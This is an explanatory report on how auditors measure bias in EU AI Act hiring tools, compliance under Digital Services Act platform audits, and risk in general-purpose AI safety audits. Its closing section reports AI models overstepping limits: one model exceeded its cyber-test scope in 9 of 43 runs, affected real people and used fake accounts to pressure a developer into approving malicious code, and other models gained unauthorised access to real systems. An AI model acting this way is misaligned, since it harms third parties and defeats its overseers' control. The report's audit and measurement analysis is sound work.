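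The high-risk duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit, education and welfare. It postponed them to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The amendment did not change the duties for the Annex III uses, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

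The standards are also late. The table shows where the most relevant ones stood in early December 2026 ("prEN" marks a draft).

| Subject | Article of the Act | Standard | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | German public enquiry ended on 11 November 2026 |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | Public enquiry opened in October 2026 |
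| Dataset quality | 10 | prEN 18284 | Draft, which relies on prEN 18283 for bias |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |

The standard the Commission has cited deals with how a company organises its work, so no cited standard yet explains how to test for bias. In 2024, CEN and CENELEC adopted an international specification on treating unwanted bias, but *Standardised bias?* points out that it is a technical recommendation rather than a standard.

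### What the draft bias standard requires

Napolitano describes the current draft of prEN 18283. It would have a provider do the following:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the categories in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.
2. Choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice.
3. Set a tolerance, meaning the largest error or disparity it will accept, before testing.
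4. Test the data and the system's output. Testing outcomes in the real world is only recommended.
5. Record all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

The first step covers far more characteristics than New York's audits, which look only at sex, race and ethnicity. Article 21 also lists age, disability, religion, language and sexual orientation, among others. Few providers will have data on all of these, and the standard will give them little help in deciding when they may collect it. Davenport leads the working group drafting the bias standard. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, he explains that the group did not standardise the Act's exception for sensitive data because the exception is a conditional permission rather than a requirement, and because the group did not know how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

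The second step has no default metric. The draft says that the disparity measures can't all be optimised at once, and leaves the provider to choose which matters most. The provider therefore makes the first decision on a question that judges would otherwise settle case by case.

The third step stops a provider from choosing a tolerance to suit the result. The draft also requires the provider to show that the system is acceptable, much as in an equivalence test, so uncertainty counts against the provider.

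The draft's scope may be a weakness. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary published by the German standards institute DIN, says the draft includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer. Suppose an employer asks for a tool that favours unbroken careers, and the tool ranks mothers lower as a result. The employer wanted the preference, so a provider might argue that the disparity is not unwanted bias. The summary adds "in the context of the AI Act", which may rule out that reading, but the final text should settle it.

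### A bias profile for a CV-screening tool

The invented profile below describes a tool that forwards about 40% of applicants to a recruiter. The provider tested the tool on 2,000 men and 2,000 women. For the comparison by age, experienced recruiters identified 300 qualified applicants over 50 and 300 younger ones. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals, except in the fourth row, which gives a one-sided 95% limit.

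| Risk | What is tested | Metric and reason | Tolerance | Result | Shown to be acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few women in the training data | Data | Women's share of training CVs ÷ their share of applicants | At least 0.90 | 45% ÷ 48% = 0.94 | Yes |
| The tool has learned to prefer men from past hiring | Output | Impact ratio, because past hiring decisions may be biased | At least 0.85 | 38% ÷ 40% = 0.95 (0.89 to 1.01) | Yes |
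| The tool misses qualified people over 50 | Output | Gap in true positive rates, because the recruiters' labels are reliable | At most 5 points | 80% − 78% = 2 points (−3.5 to 7.5) | No |
| The tool penalises names common among ethnic minorities | Output | Share of paired CVs rejected only under the minority name | At most 1% | 4 of 1,000 (up to 0.9%) | Yes |
| Recruiters reject the women whom the tool forwards | Real-world outcome | Impact ratio among people hired | None set | Not tested | Not required |

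In the third row, the two-point gap is far from statistically significant in such a small sample, so an ordinary test would have found no problem. The draft puts the burden of proof on the provider, who has to find more evidence or improve the tool. If the gap stayed at two points, the provider would need about 1,000 qualified people in each age group to show that the true gap was below five points.

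But the provider also chose the five-point tolerance. If it had set eight points before the test, the tool would have passed on the same data. Nothing in Napolitano's account suggests that the draft limits tolerances, and the requirement to justify a metric does not by itself stop a provider from choosing a generous tolerance.

The test in the last row is the most serious omission, because applicants care about being hired. A provider may have a good excuse for omitting it, since the employer holds the records of who got the job. But because the test is optional, a tool could meet the standard without anyone checking whether it affects who gets hired.

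### What may still change

After the public enquiry, a draft standard goes to a formal vote, the standards bodies publish it, and the Commission assesses it before citing it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the quality-management draft failed its first vote and drew 1,288 comments in an enquiry that closed at the end of January 2026. The Commission still cited the finished standard in October.

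If the enquiry on bias closes around the new year and the remaining steps take as long, the Commission would cite the standard in about September 2027. Providers of hiring tools would then have less than three months before their duties begin.

The mandatory test of a system's output may be the part most open to challenge. *It's complicated* (2025), a legal analysis of the Act's fairness rules, warns that a standard cannot necessarily go beyond the law, for example by requiring discrimination tests for output when the law requires them only for input data. Article 10 is mainly about data, so a commenter could argue that it does not support mandatory output tests. Dropping these tests would be a mistake, because a model can produce a disparity even when its training data are representative.

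### Most providers assess themselves

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must do a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider does this without an outside assessor. *It's complicated* notes that the Act regulates how these assessments work but does not prescribe their specific content, so the standards matter even more.

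Self-assessment makes some sense because the provider has the data, knows the model and can test it before anyone gets hurt. But the same company chooses the metric, sets the tolerance, runs the test and benefits if the tool passes. A separate internal team could reduce the conflict of interest, though it would still report to the same management.

Napolitano adds that a provider can declare that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk. The Act as adopted in 2024 does not allow this for systems that profile people, which should rule it out for most tools that score job applicants.

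### What affected people can see

Normally only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, not applicants. Napolitano objects that people have no right to know in advance which fairness objective a provider chose, what biases it found or how much disparity it considers acceptable. The Act and data protection law give people some rights to an explanation of automated decisions. But an applicant over 50 would not learn from an explanation of one rejection that the provider never managed to show its tool treats older people acceptably.

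Discrimination may therefore come to light only if someone outside goes looking for it. Two national equality bodies found that Facebook's delivery of job adverts was discriminatory, but only after a campaign group had investigated it. A case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA reached the EU's Court of Justice because someone who had been refused credit challenged the decision. Job applicants who never learn that a badly chosen threshold kept them from getting an interview cannot challenge the decision.

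New York's law does better here, despite its flaws, because researchers could collect the published ratios and find errors in them. A public summary of each bias profile, with the groups, metrics, tolerances and results, would let researchers do the same in Europe. The summary would reveal little about how a model works, so protecting trade secrets seems a weak reason to withhold it.

### The dispute over the standards bodies

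Harmonised standards began as a tool for product safety. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* notes that neither they nor the CE mark, the label that shows a product meets EU rules, had previously been used to show compliance with fundamental rights. Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw, two experts involved in drafting the AI standards, think the standard-setting process works well for making products compatible and setting minimum levels of health and safety, but lacks the public scrutiny and participation that questions of rights need (University of Birmingham, *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*).

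Taking part in standardisation is expensive. At a CEN and CENELEC event in January 2026, the trade unions said in their presentation that only "professional" standardisers could afford it. National standards institutes cast the votes, and the unions do not have the 34 experts they would need to lobby the institute in each member country. The unions can give a formal opinion on a draft, but they said this right has "limited teeth". Reading a draft can also cost money. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the draft risk-management standard from €173.40.

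The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group objected that the public could not see who sat on JTC 21, whose interests they represented or what the working groups' minutes said. In a letter about the case, the Ombudsman acknowledged that CEN and CENELEC would have to make not only technical choices but also "broader discretionary choices" about the level of rights protection.

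The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) had already defended the process. It called transparency a key principle of standard-setting and said that a code of conduct binds every participant and that committee leaders remind them of it at the start of each meeting. The code covers how members should behave but does not tell outsiders who they are. The European Ombudsman later praised the Commission's constructive engagement with the inquiry, but the office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, still called for more openness.

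The standards bodies have made efforts to include more people. JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness, and 146 of its 195 eligible participants answered a survey about who takes part. Public enquiries also invite comments from outside the committee, after the Commission has reviewed the drafts. However, speed conflicts with openness. CEN and CENELEC (2025) promised "inclusive" standards, and in the same statement they asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts.

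The main business argument for common rules is that they are fairer and cheaper. In its formal request for the standards, the European Commission said they would help companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, compete on equal terms, and would indirectly lower costs for consumers. This is a good argument for a common procedure, but it is weaker when each provider sets its own tolerance. A vendor that sets a strict limit may then lose sales to a competitor that sets a loose one and claims compliance with the same standard.

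In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the EESC, an EU advisory committee of employers, workers and other groups, takes a position between the two sides. It wants standards to remain technical tools that do not regulate workers' rights. That line is hard to draw for hiring software, because the formula for an impact ratio is technical, but deciding that 0.85 is good enough affects who gets an interview. The most defensible division would leave the procedure to the standards bodies and have a public authority set minimum tolerances for common uses, or at least publish examples of what it would reject.

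### What an inspector could check

An authority that obtained the profile of the CV tool would see that the provider had not tested for disability, although the Charter lists it. It could judge whether each metric suits the stated risk, and check whether the tolerances are dated earlier than the results. If it also had the test data, it could recalculate every figure and check whether the test applicants resemble the people who apply in practice.

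The profile would not reveal what the provider did before writing it. A company that had privately measured the age gap could set the tolerance at eight points, date the document and then run the official test. Demanding the logs of every test run would make this harder to hide, though a provider could still run trials without logging them. A recalculation also can't show whether a tolerance is lawful, because EU equality law has no fixed threshold.

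The profile also would not show how the tool performs for a particular employer. The impact ratio of 0.95 applies when the tool forwards about 40% of applicants, and an employer that interviews only the top 5% could get a much worse ratio.

An outside auditor would have to ask for the profile, and the provider could refuse. An auditor with access to the tool could still repeat the paired test of names, which needs no records from the provider. An employer can refuse to buy the tool unless it gets a copy of the profile. It can also use its own hiring records to run the outcome test that the provider was free to skip.

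## When the auditor chooses the metric: platform audits under the EU Digital Services Act

Most providers under the AI Act will test their own systems, but the Digital Services Act requires an outside auditor. Every online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent organisation once a year to check its compliance with duties ranging from handling complaints to protecting children. The first 19 reports came out at the end of 2024 and the third round in late 2026. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the platforms that must be audited, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). A new platform's first audit period starts four months after the Commission notifies it, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that start, so ChatGPT's is due by about December 2027.

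### What the auditor has to establish

The Act sets no metric for most of these duties, so the auditor has to find one. The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024):

1. The platform describes its internal controls and gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance.
2. The auditor estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion about each duty.
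3. The auditor sets criteria based on the platform's benchmarks, along with a materiality threshold, the point at which errors would affect the conclusion.
4. The auditor gathers evidence, which must be relevant, sufficient and reliable.
5. For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

The auditor chooses the metric, but starts from the platform's own benchmark. If the platform meets a benchmark that the auditor would like to change, the prescribed conclusion is "positive with comments". Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) predicted in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that an auditor's doubts about a benchmark would rarely change the outcome.

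Auditors must reach their conclusions with "reasonable assurance", which the rules define as a high but not absolute level of confidence, without giving a percentage. The term comes from financial auditing, where auditors work from samples and can miss a sophisticated fraud. Google told the Commission that auditors would apply it inconsistently in such a new field. Booking.com said other sectors generally reserve it for highly quantitative questions. Both companies stood to gain from a lower standard, but their objections were reasonable, because an auditor can hardly be confident that a platform's measures for children are "appropriate and proportionate" without a way to measure whether they are.

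The rules are also ambiguous about whether auditors must test algorithms. The preamble says that audits of algorithmic systems should include tests, for example in simulated environments or by scraping data from the live service. The binding articles require analysis of every duty, but tests of the algorithm only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers tests necessary. An auditor who has no such doubts and sees no need for tests can rely largely on the platform's records.

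### Why accounting firms do the work

According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Terzis and colleagues had expected the large accounting firms to dominate. These firms already work for most big companies, and "reasonable assurance" is a term from their own profession. The Commission also clarified in the final rules that a firm may audit a platform's compliance even if it has audited the platform's accounts. Firms that lack technical expertise can subcontract it.

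The accountants followed a standard from their own profession, ISAE 3000, which is used internationally for assurance work other than auditing past financial information. Under it, auditors inspect documents or code, watch staff at work, ask questions, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat procedures themselves. These methods work well for stable controls. If a company requires two signatures for a payment in March, it probably still will in June, but a recommender system that keeps learning from new data may behave differently after three months.

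The platform also chooses and pays the auditor. In the first round, FTI Consulting gave X negative conclusions on how it assessed and reduced risks to society, partly because X had not properly analysed the influence of its recommender system. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and hired a different firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was investigating, in line with guidance from an industry group whose members include BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG. X could predict that BDO would follow this guidance, so the change looks convenient for X, although changing auditors is legal and some other EU audit regimes require it to protect independence.

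### Four reports and three duties

In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared how auditors measured the same three legal duties in four first-round reports. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The researchers coded about 180 pages of the reports for the methods, evidence, limitations and conclusions on each duty.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
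|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings were available and easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the settings worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no adverts based on profiling | Said it had validated how YouTube separates minors from adults | Accepted the user's stated age | Age detection not examined, because of a Commission investigation |
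| Target no adverts using sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Relied on a contract that made the data controller responsible | Tested whether the system blocked adverts with forbidden keywords |

A setting that was easy to find but did nothing could pass Meta's check for the first duty and fail YouTube's. Even YouTube's auditors didn't report how much the recommendations changed. None of the checks for the third duty would reveal whether advertisers could reach people with an illness indirectly, for instance by targeting an interest that many of them share.

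The Facebook and Instagram reports were nearly identical in method and conclusions, although people use the two platforms differently. KPMG, which audited TikTok, was the most open about what it could not establish, and it gave TikTok negative conclusions on those points. The other platforms received positive conclusions on similar technical questions.

This pattern comes from only four reports by two firms, so it could reflect a difference between EY and KPMG, but the incentive is still worrying. Under the Commission's rules, "negative" means that the auditor is reasonably sure the platform broke a duty. An auditor who lacks evidence is supposed to explain why no conclusion was possible, so missing evidence alone should not produce a negative result.

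### When is a platform reasonably certain that a user is a minor?

The ban on adverts based on profiling applies when a platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. This standard describes the platform's knowledge of the user, whereas "reasonable assurance" describes the auditor's confidence in the audit, and the law sets no numerical threshold for either.

YouTube's auditors wrote that they had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that the platform classified minors and adults properly, but the public report has no error rate or description of the method. Figures may exist in a confidential annex, which Solarova and colleagues could not see. Meta's auditors accepted a user's stated age as enough for reasonable certainty, so they did not need to measure accuracy.

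To see how much this choice matters, suppose a platform has 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, and relies on the age each user gives at sign-up. Forty of the minors gave an adult's age, and all the adults gave their true age.

| Metric | Result |
|---|---|
| Users whom the platform treats according to their stated age | 100% |
| Users whom it classifies correctly | 96% |
| Minors whom it classifies as minors | 60% |

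All three figures are correct, but only the last shows that 40% of the minors could receive profiled adverts. Overall accuracy looks good because most users are adults.

Meta's reading has some legal support, since the Act does not oblige platforms to process extra personal data to identify minors. A platform that knows only a false age may not be breaking the ban. But many platforms infer users' interests from their behaviour, and some also infer age. If a platform has inferred that a user is probably 14, the auditor seems to have little reason to consider only the stated age. The auditor should use a sample of users whose ages are known to report the share of minors that the platform recognises, and leave the Commission or a court to decide what share the law requires.

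### Have later audits measured better?

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 second-round reports with those from the first round. KPMG itself audits platforms, so it is not a neutral observer.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

These are shares of conclusions on individual duties. The overall opinion was still negative for 19 of the 23 services, mainly because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The YouTube audit report published by Google (2024) lists 65 applicable duties. If each had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, 98% of such reports would have a negative overall opinion.

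The share of negative conclusions can fall even if neither the auditors' measurements nor the platforms have improved, because the percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. When BDO declined to judge duties on which FTI had reached negative conclusions, the negative share fell without any change on X. The share also depends on the unit of counting. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any platform, but its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that conclusion once for every duty in the article.

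Most second-round reports had a table of conclusions for each duty, which makes them easier to compare, but some still did not consistently explain how the auditor had tested each duty. Auditors also had no common approach to the general duty to protect minors. They no longer reached negative conclusions on recommender systems, but they still wanted platforms to explain how they weight the factors behind recommendations. On risks to society, auditors found that platforms often failed to link their safety measures to anything measurable.

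The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors should give later audits a common reference point. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library of the third-round reports that returns passages with page references. Researchers can use it to compare how auditors tested the same duty.

### Measuring what users see

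Solarova and colleagues want to add behavioural audits to the accountants' checks. The auditor writes scenarios that specify a type of user and a set of actions, and automated accounts or real people carry them out. Because the scenarios can run for weeks, they can reveal changes that a single inspection would miss.

Two measures are especially useful for harmful content:

prevalence = views of harmful content ÷ all views

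exposure = users who saw harmful content at least once ÷ all users

Suppose 1,000 teenagers each watch 200 videos in a week, and 400 of the 200,000 views are of videos that promote self-harm. Prevalence, the share of views that are of such videos, is 0.2%. If 400 teenagers saw one such video each, exposure, the share of teenagers who saw at least one, is 40%. If two teenagers account for all 400 views, exposure is only 0.2%, but those two may be in serious danger. An auditor should therefore report both measures, along with how many users saw a large number of these videos.

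Simulated accounts can show what a certain behaviour leads to, such as whether lingering on diet videos brings more extreme ones, but they can't supply these figures for real users. To estimate real exposure, an auditor can ask people to donate data, either by installing a browser extension that records what they see or by requesting their history from the platform and passing it on. But a teenager in distress may be especially unlikely to volunteer. Simulated accounts and data donation work well together because donated histories can make the accounts more realistic.

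The sample also has to cover the right countries, languages and times. The Commission's rules require auditors to consider personalisation, changes to the service and groups such as minors, and to justify the sample size. Suppose harmful content makes up 0.1% of views in a platform's main languages, which account for 90% of all views, and 1% in its smaller languages. Overall prevalence is 0.19%, and an auditor who measured only that would miss the higher rate in the smaller languages. A random sample of 10,000 views would include about 1,000 from those languages, about 10 of them harmful. The 95% confidence interval for prevalence in the smaller languages would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

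If the auditor instead took 5,000 views from each set of languages, the interval would narrow to about 0.7% to 1.3%. The auditor could still recover the overall figure by weighting the two results 90% and 10%. These intervals assume independent views, but videos recommended to the same person tend to be similar, so adding users usually helps more than collecting more views from each user. The auditor should also spread the sample over the year, because views from a quiet week in February are weak evidence of what people see during an election campaign.

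### A test for profiled adverts

Solarova and colleagues, for example, outline a test of the ban on profiled adverts to minors. The auditor creates one set of accounts for 14- to 17-year-olds and another for 18- to 25-year-olds. The two sets have the same mix of interests, such as beauty, gaming and fitness, and the same mix of genders and EU countries. The auditor builds each account's history by searching for and watching videos on its topic, then uses the account for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The auditor counts the adverts that match each account's interests. If the minors' accounts do not receive significantly fewer of these adverts than the adults' accounts, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors.

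The design is good, but the rule for interpreting the result has two flaws. It treats a failure to find a difference as proof of a violation, and it compares minors with adults, although the law bans showing profiled adverts to minors regardless of how many adults see them. It would be better to compare minors who have different interests. If 10% of the adverts shown to minors interested in beauty are about gaming, then about 10% of those shown to minors interested in gaming should be too, unless the platform is using their profiles. The table applies both rules to invented results.

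| Adverts seen per group | Matches: adults | Matches: minors | Expected without profiling | Proposed rule | Better reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 30% | 10% | Profiling not shown | Minors are probably being profiled |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 10% | Profiling | Too few adverts to tell |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% | Profiling | No sign that the platform profiles either group |

In the first row, minors see significantly fewer matching adverts than adults but three times as many as they would by chance. The adult accounts are still useful for checking the method. If adults also see no more matching adverts than they would by chance, either the platform does not profile them or the test can't detect the profiling.

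The auditor also has to rule out the possibility that adverts were chosen to suit the current video rather than the user, for example by having all accounts watch the same videos during the count. To clear a platform, the auditor should set a tolerance in advance and use an equivalence test. The number of accounts matters more than the number of adverts, for the same reason as with views.

Several platforms have stopped showing adverts to minors, which makes the test much easier. If the auditor sees no adverts in 3,000 independent opportunities to show one, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. But the simulated minors give their age as under 18, so neither version of the test would reveal what happens to a 14-year-old who claims to be 20. To cover that case, the auditor would need to measure the share of minors that the platform recognises as minors.

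Behavioural audits have other weaknesses. The auditor needs different software for each platform, simulated users behave less naturally than people, and earlier results have been hard to reproduce, as the repeated TikTok studies showed. Behavioural audits also can't check how a company handles complaints or stores records, so they can't replace the accountants' work.

### Checking platforms' own figures

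Auditors often rely on what platforms report about themselves. They can check some of these reports with simulated accounts, because they know exactly what each account has done. In an earlier study that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who checked only that explanations existed would have missed that these were false.

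Another approach is to compare a platform's figures with one another. In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) did this for Instagram by checking whether the numbers within a report added up, matched other sources, and made sense over time.

In Instagram's first transparency report, the listed categories of removed content added up to 4.9 million, but the reported total was 76.3 million. The total included unnamed "other violations", which may account for the difference, but readers could not tell what 94% of the removals were for. Spam is a likely explanation, since it first appeared as a category in the second report, where it made up 80% of removals.

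For the second check, the researchers used a public database to which platforms must send a statement of reasons for their moderation decisions. They compared the number of accounts that Instagram said it had terminated with the number in the database.

| Transparency report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database | Database compared with report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 15.4 million | 9.0 million | 41% lower |
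| Third | 18.0 million | 12.6 million | 30% lower |
| Fourth | 18.5 million | 23.7 million | 28% higher |

It isn't clear from the mismatch which source is wrong, if either is. Instagram's reports refer to "terminations" and its database entries to "restrictions", so they may count different things. An outside researcher can't check further, but the official auditor has a legal right to the platform's data and systems. The auditor could trace a random sample of terminated accounts from Instagram's internal logs to both sources, which would be a better use of that access than another interview with management.

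Total removals fell by 91%, from 76.3 million in the first report to 6.8 million in the fourth, and the reports did not explain why. There may have been less harmful content, less enforcement or a change in how removals were counted. Removals are therefore a poor substitute for prevalence, which would help distinguish these possibilities.

Platforms also measure their own accuracy in different ways. Instagram reported that 8.4% of automated decisions were overturned, while TikTok reported an error rate of 1.4%. These figures are not directly comparable, because an overturn rate normally depends on which decisions people challenge and can miss mistakes that nobody contested.

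Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, used the same database to look for signs that eight platforms had changed their moderation around the European elections of June 2024. They found no meaningful change in 1.58 billion statements covering eight months. The platforms may have done little, or the database may have been too crude to show what they did. Some entries are also hard to believe, such as X's, which showed a delay of exactly zero days between the publication of content and its moderation.

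Official auditors must check that published figures contain no material errors. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined how they did this for the first 19 platforms and search engines and found significant problems with verification. By the second round, auditors were objecting that some platforms had not published the accuracy figures that the law requires for each EU language. The Commission discussed the database and the transparency reports with platforms and national regulators on 2 December 2026.

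### How far to standardise

If every auditor used the same metrics, the public could compare YouTube with TikTok, and a platform would gain less from hiring an auditor with easier standards. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, which examines how platforms report risks to elections, calls for clearer benchmarks and for indicators that would let outsiders check whether safety measures work.

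But the Act covers services as different as TikTok, Wikipedia and the marketplace AliExpress. A measure of harmful recommendations makes little sense for a marketplace whose main risk is dangerous products. Solarova and colleagues want more standardisation, but they also warn that too much would produce rigid rules that can't keep up. TikTok's explanations feature, for example, had disappeared by the time they wrote their paper, so a test designed around it would already have been useless. Platforms can also prepare for a test they know is coming.

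The sensible compromise is to standardise metrics for each duty rather than for each platform, and to agree on definitions before setting thresholds. For profiled adverts, every platform with young users and adverts could report the share of known minors it recognises, the share of adults it mistakes for minors, and how many more matching adverts minors see than they would without profiling. For broader risks, auditors could choose which harms to examine on each service but calculate prevalence and exposure the same way on all of them. The Commission could recommend this in guidelines, which are easier to revise than legislation when a platform changes.

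## Measuring general-purpose AI models in safety audits

Auditors can count the applicants a hiring tool forwards or the harmful recommendations a video platform makes. But a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT-6 writes code, answers medical questions and operates other software for its users. No single outcome covers all of these uses, and customers may find new ones that nobody has tested.

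An average over many tasks still depends on which tasks the auditor includes. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or tests of ability, into one index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports an index score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scores 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. An auditor who worries that a model could write attack software should probably give more weight to the software engineering scores.

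Safety audits also deal with catastrophes that have not happened, so there are no past cases to count. Test runs without a disaster are only limited evidence that a model is safe. A failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks would probably not show up in 3,000 runs, but a model that carries out ten million tasks a day would fail this way about 1,000 times a day.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

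Auditors therefore measure the conditions a catastrophe would require: the model can cause harm, it tends to do so or a user wants it to, and the protections fail.

| What is measured | Question | Example metric | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the model do? | Automation rate | Projects done at least as well as a professional did them ÷ all projects |
| Propensity | What does it tend to do? | Rate of unsanctioned actions | Runs in which the model exceeds its task ÷ all runs |
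| Safeguards | How well do the protections hold? | Attack success rate | Attacks that get a harmful answer ÷ attacks tried |

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video editing, and human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached an automation rate of 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects. This rate measures general ability, so an auditor concerned with a particular danger would need tasks that represent that danger.

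The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. This gives a propensity rate of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. But the rate counts all nine runs equally, including one in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

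A count of incidents also depends on how thoroughly someone searches for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real systems. A fourth case was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. An auditor should still report the search method alongside the count.

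The attack success rate against a safeguard shows how often attackers get past it when it is switched on, but not whether it is switched on everywhere. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on some of its traffic for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious item in the company's risk report.

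Suppose a filter stops 98% of the attacks it screens but covers only 95% of traffic. If attacks are spread evenly across traffic and every unfiltered one succeeds, the overall success rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 7%. An attacker who knows where the gap is would succeed far more often. Auditors should therefore measure how much traffic a filter covers as well as the share of screened attacks it stops.

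### One label, several quantities

Auditors can choose from many ready-made safety tests. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and records how each one defines its metrics. Across these benchmarks, the same metric name often refers to different quantities, so scores that share a name may not be comparable.

The F1 score is one example. It combines precision with recall, which is another name for the true positive rate:

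F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The same filter, tested on the same messages, can have different F1 scores depending on how F1 is calculated. For example, a filter might check 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and flag 100, of which 60 are harmful. If "positive" means harmful, precision and recall are both 60%, so F1 is 0.60. If "positive" means safe, the filter correctly passes 860 of the 900 safe messages along with 40 harmful ones, and F1 is 0.96. A third common version, macro F1, averages the two and gives 0.78. The differences are even larger among the benchmarks in the catalogue, because one F1 score may concern categories of harmful content while another concerns factual claims that a source doesn't support.

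A high refusal rate is good on the SafetyPrompts benchmark, which measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, but bad on OR-Bench, which measures how often it refuses safe ones. The table shows three invented models, each given 100 pairs of requests. Each pair contains one harmful request and one harmless request that sounds alarming.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Pairs handled correctly |
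|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Cautious | 95 | 40 | 55 |
| Permissive | 85 | 5 | 80 |

The model that refuses everything has a perfect score on the first measure and the worst possible score on the second. The last column counts a pair only if the model refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one. It assumes that each model's mistakes fall in different pairs. The NESSiE benchmark uses a joint score of this kind, testing whether a model both withholds forbidden information and provides authorised information. Solanke points out that a model can't do well on such a score by always refusing or always answering.

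A joint score treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so it still needs interpretation. The permissive model would be better for ordinary questions about household chemicals. If the harmful requests were about making biological weapons, letting through 15 instead of 5 could matter much more than refusing 35 harmless users.

Attack success rates vary in the same way. Some benchmarks count every successful attack, while others count each attack strategy once or grade how severe the harmful answer is. Ten successful attacks that use the same strategy can therefore count as ten or as one. Some benchmarks also publish several metrics calculated from the same runs, and an auditor could mistake these for independent evidence.

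The catalogue is convincing evidence that the labels are unreliable, but it doesn't show how often they mislead anyone. Solanke acknowledges that a systematic count of repeated labels would strengthen the argument. The catalogue also shows gaps in coverage and maintenance, as 165 of the 195 benchmarks are only in English and 137 have stale code repositories. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI had reviewed eight more AI benchmarks and judged one verified and three flawed. The other four did not provide enough information for a verdict.

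### Two models that tied on an index

Even a carefully built index can be a poor proxy for the ability an auditor cares about. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...?*). The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index but averaged 82% and 65%, respectively, on the work tasks.

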